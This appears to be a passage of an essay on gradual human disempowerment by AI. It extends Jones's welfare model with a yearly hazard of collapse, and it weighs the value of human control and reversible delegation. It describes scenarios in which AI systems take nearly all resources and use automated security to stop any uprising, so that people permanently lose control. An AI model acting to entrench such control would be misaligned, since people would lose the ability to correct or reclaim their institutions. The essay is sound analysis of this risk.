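*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that gradual problems leave time to respond. People might notice an AI takeover or coup only when it was too late to stop, but they would see how a slow loss of influence worked as it happened and could use powerful AI to fight it. If everyone faced poverty, everyone would have a strong reason to act. Moderately misaligned AI might not stay misaligned, because people could assign millions of AI researchers, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person, to improve it.

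One of the paper's co-authors replies that people may not adopt a solution even if one exists. If safer AI performs worse, firms and states that use it will lose to competitors that don't. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* later makes the best case it can for gradual disempowerment as a danger and identifies another obstacle. In that scenario, AI systems take more than 99% of resources for worthless ends, but nobody expects to die, so people have little selfish reason to stop them. The author concludes that this danger is coherent but not large.

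Comfort therefore weakens the argument for waiting. People have no strong incentive to act until they are losing their incomes, and by then they may have lost the power to do so. Waiting is reasonable only if people keep their ability to intervene.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička expects much more resistance. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that worsens the decline but none that slows it. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Workers displaced by AI may be highly skilled and better able to organise. Jedlička imagines open conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs depend on the technology, and people it has displaced. He also doubts that China, the European Union and the United States would all follow the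 same path, because their institutions are so different.

Jedlička compares the warnings to a rumour that causes a bank run, except that they could prevent the predicted harm by making people afraid enough to stop AI development before it became dangerous. He calls the resulting upheaval a social singularity, because society changes abruptly in anticipation of a technological breakthrough that may never come.

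Jedlička's history makes a smooth decline seem less likely, but it also shows the limits of resistance. The direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived. Later workers could put pressure on employers by striking because factories needed them, but people whose work nobody needs would not have that leverage. Kulveit and colleagues also expect automated security to hold back a revolution. Jedlička accepts that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order, and that people could permanently lose control even while living peacefully with AI. His critique is mainly a reason to lower the probability that humanity becomes powerless. It is less reassuring about what happens afterwards, because permanently disempowered people by definition cannot push back.

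### What a small yearly risk does to the score

Jones's richer model can represent the possibility that comfort fails with a hazard rate, h, at which powerless people lose everything and score zero from then on. This need not mean that they all die, because with γ = 2 the model also gives a score of zero to anyone living on a seventh of today's average US consumption. The absolute disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe could be that severe.

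Jones notes that only the sum of ordinary mortality and extinction risk matters in his simpler model, not how the total is divided between them. The same reasoning applies here, so h is added to the mortality rate. With γ = 2, 10% growth and 1% mortality, the score per person now alive is

U = 7 / (0.02 + h) − 1 / (0.12 + h)

When h is zero, this gives 341.7, as before. When h is 0.1%, it gives 325.1, almost exactly the score for a future without AI. A 0.1% yearly risk of losing everything therefore cancels the benefit of growing at 10% instead of 2% forever. The planner would treat this risk as equivalent to a rise in mortality from 1% to 1.1%, which cuts life expectancy from 100 years to about 91.

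The table shows the break-even hazard for different curvatures. These calculations extend Jones's model and don't appear in his paper. The comparison future has no such hazard, so h measures the extra danger that comes with powerlessness.

| Curvature γ | Break-even h, compared with no AI | Chance of losing everything within a century at that h | Break-even h if AI rule also halves mortality | Break-even h, compared with AI that people steer at 5% growth |
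|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75% | 53% | 1.25% | 0.39% |
| 2 | 0.10% | 10% | 0.60% | 0.035% |
| 3 | 0.04% | 4% | 0.54% | 0.012% |

With logarithmic utility, the planner accepts about a 50% chance of losing everything within a century. With γ = 2 or 3, a small danger outweighs the extra wealth. Halving mortality raises each break-even value by half a percentage point, and the planner then tolerates considerable danger because people gain so much life before the disaster.

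Timing also matters, because Kulveit and colleagues describe a slow decline. If comfort carried no risk of collapse for the first 50 years, the break-even hazard after that would be 0.30% a year when γ = 2. If collapse were certain on a known date, comfort would have to last 152 years to match a future without AI. The planner would then accept the certain ruin of everyone alive in year 153, because discounting gives their welfare so little weight today.

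The break-even hazard is also higher if the collapse is less severe. At γ = 2, it would be about 1.1% a year if people fell permanently to today's average US consumption, and about 0.4% if they fell to half that level.

Nobody has measured h, and history reveals little about it at the levels that matter. If six rentier states had each kept their citizens comfortable for 60 years, that record would still be consistent with a small risk of complete collapse. Even at a risk of 0.1% a year for each state, there would be a 70% chance of seeing no collapse. Such evidence could not settle the wide disagreement about AI. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* predicts that humans would probably not survive gradual disempowerment for long, even if AI obeyed its users and developers. If h were 2% a year, the comfort would last 50 years on average, and the score would fall to 168 at γ = 2.

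That forecast can affect the decision even if an analyst thinks it is probably wrong. Suppose they see a 90% chance that the comfort is perfectly secure and a 10% chance that the hazard is 2%. The expected score is then 324.3, just below the 325 for no AI. With logarithmic utility, the chance of the 2% hazard would have to reach 59% to cancel the advantage over no AI.

The analyst should calculate the score for each of the two hazards and then average the scores. Averaging the hazards first gives 0.2% a year and a score of only 310. This is wrong because it applies some danger to every future forever, when the comfort is probably safe and may last indefinitely.

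### The value of being able to correct mistakes

People who control their institutions can reduce h. For example, if an AI-run farming system slowly exhausts the water it depends on, citizens who still have power can respond to the first poor harvests by replacing the system or changing its instructions. Without that power, they may understand the problem equally well but have to hope the system corrects itself.

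Suppose that mistakes serious enough to ruin everyone occur at a rate of 0.2% a year, whoever is in charge, and that people with power correct nine out of ten in time. Their hazard is then 0.02% a year, while powerless people face the full 0.2%. With γ = 2 and 10% growth in both cases, the score is 338.2 with power and 310.0 without it. The difference of 28 units is equivalent to losing about 0.56 units a year, or 36% of today's consumption. Control would be worth that much to someone who cared only about consumption and survival.

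Human control would be worth having in this example even if it slowed growth. With 5% growth and a hazard of 0.02%, the future under human control scores 332.3, compared with 310.0 for the powerless world. Without any hazard, the planner preferred the powerless world.

The power to correct mistakes has this value even if nobody ever uses it. The two countries with identical pension systems received the same score earlier because both systems worked forever, but someone choosing between the countries at the start can't know that neither system will fail. If there is any chance of failure, the country that can take the system back has the higher expected score.

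The Industrial Revolution offers some support for this argument. Carvalho thinks it avoided catastrophe partly because of universal suffrage and the welfare state. Governments built welfare states to reduce the threat of socialist revolution, so people's ability to disrupt society helped correct the harm industrialisation was causing. If AI removed that ability, governments might make no concessions in a similar crisis.

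But people can also use power to make things worse. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes humans as selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and suggests that refusing to hand control to aligned AI could be a grave mistake. Suppose human rule carried a 0.1% yearly risk of a disaster, such as a nuclear war, and AI rule would eliminate that risk. With γ = 2, the human-run future with 5% growth would score 319.2 and the AI-run world 341.7. Human control would then lower expected welfare, and a planner who cared only about consumption and survival should give it up.

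This is a good reason to let a trustworthy AI make many decisions, but a weaker reason to make the arrangement irreversible. A society could delegate almost everything and still keep a slow, demanding procedure for taking control back, perhaps one that required several votes over several years. That would prevent some rash decisions while leaving a remedy if people had misjudged the AI. An irreversible handover is better only if people reclaiming control unwisely is a greater danger than their being unable to reclaim it when they need to.

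An analyst who includes h has to avoid counting the same danger again in ω, the share of welfare lost to powerlessness itself. Someone who demands a large raise to live without elections may partly fear what an unaccountable government could do to their income or safety.

### When the comfort really is secure

Adding a hazard fixes the model only if powerlessness is dangerous. If the AI systems never make a serious mistake and never stop providing for people, h is zero and the score returns to 341.7. The planner then again prefers this world to one that people control and that grows at 5%.

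The repair can even raise the score when people lose control more firmly. Suppose the AI systems install security that detects every uprising before it begins, and this prevents wars that might have destroyed the food supply. That lowers h and raises the score. The security also removes the last realistic chance that people will regain their power, but this loss doesn't affect the score.

Kulveit and colleagues object that humanity could no longer direct resources towards ends of its own choosing, and this objection applies fully to this secure world. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes a future that could also arise there, in which people live on while AI systems use nearly everything else for projects that no human values. Nobody in that future has to go hungry or die early, so no value of h can represent what people have lost. An analyst who considers this a loss has to include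 it directly in the utility function.
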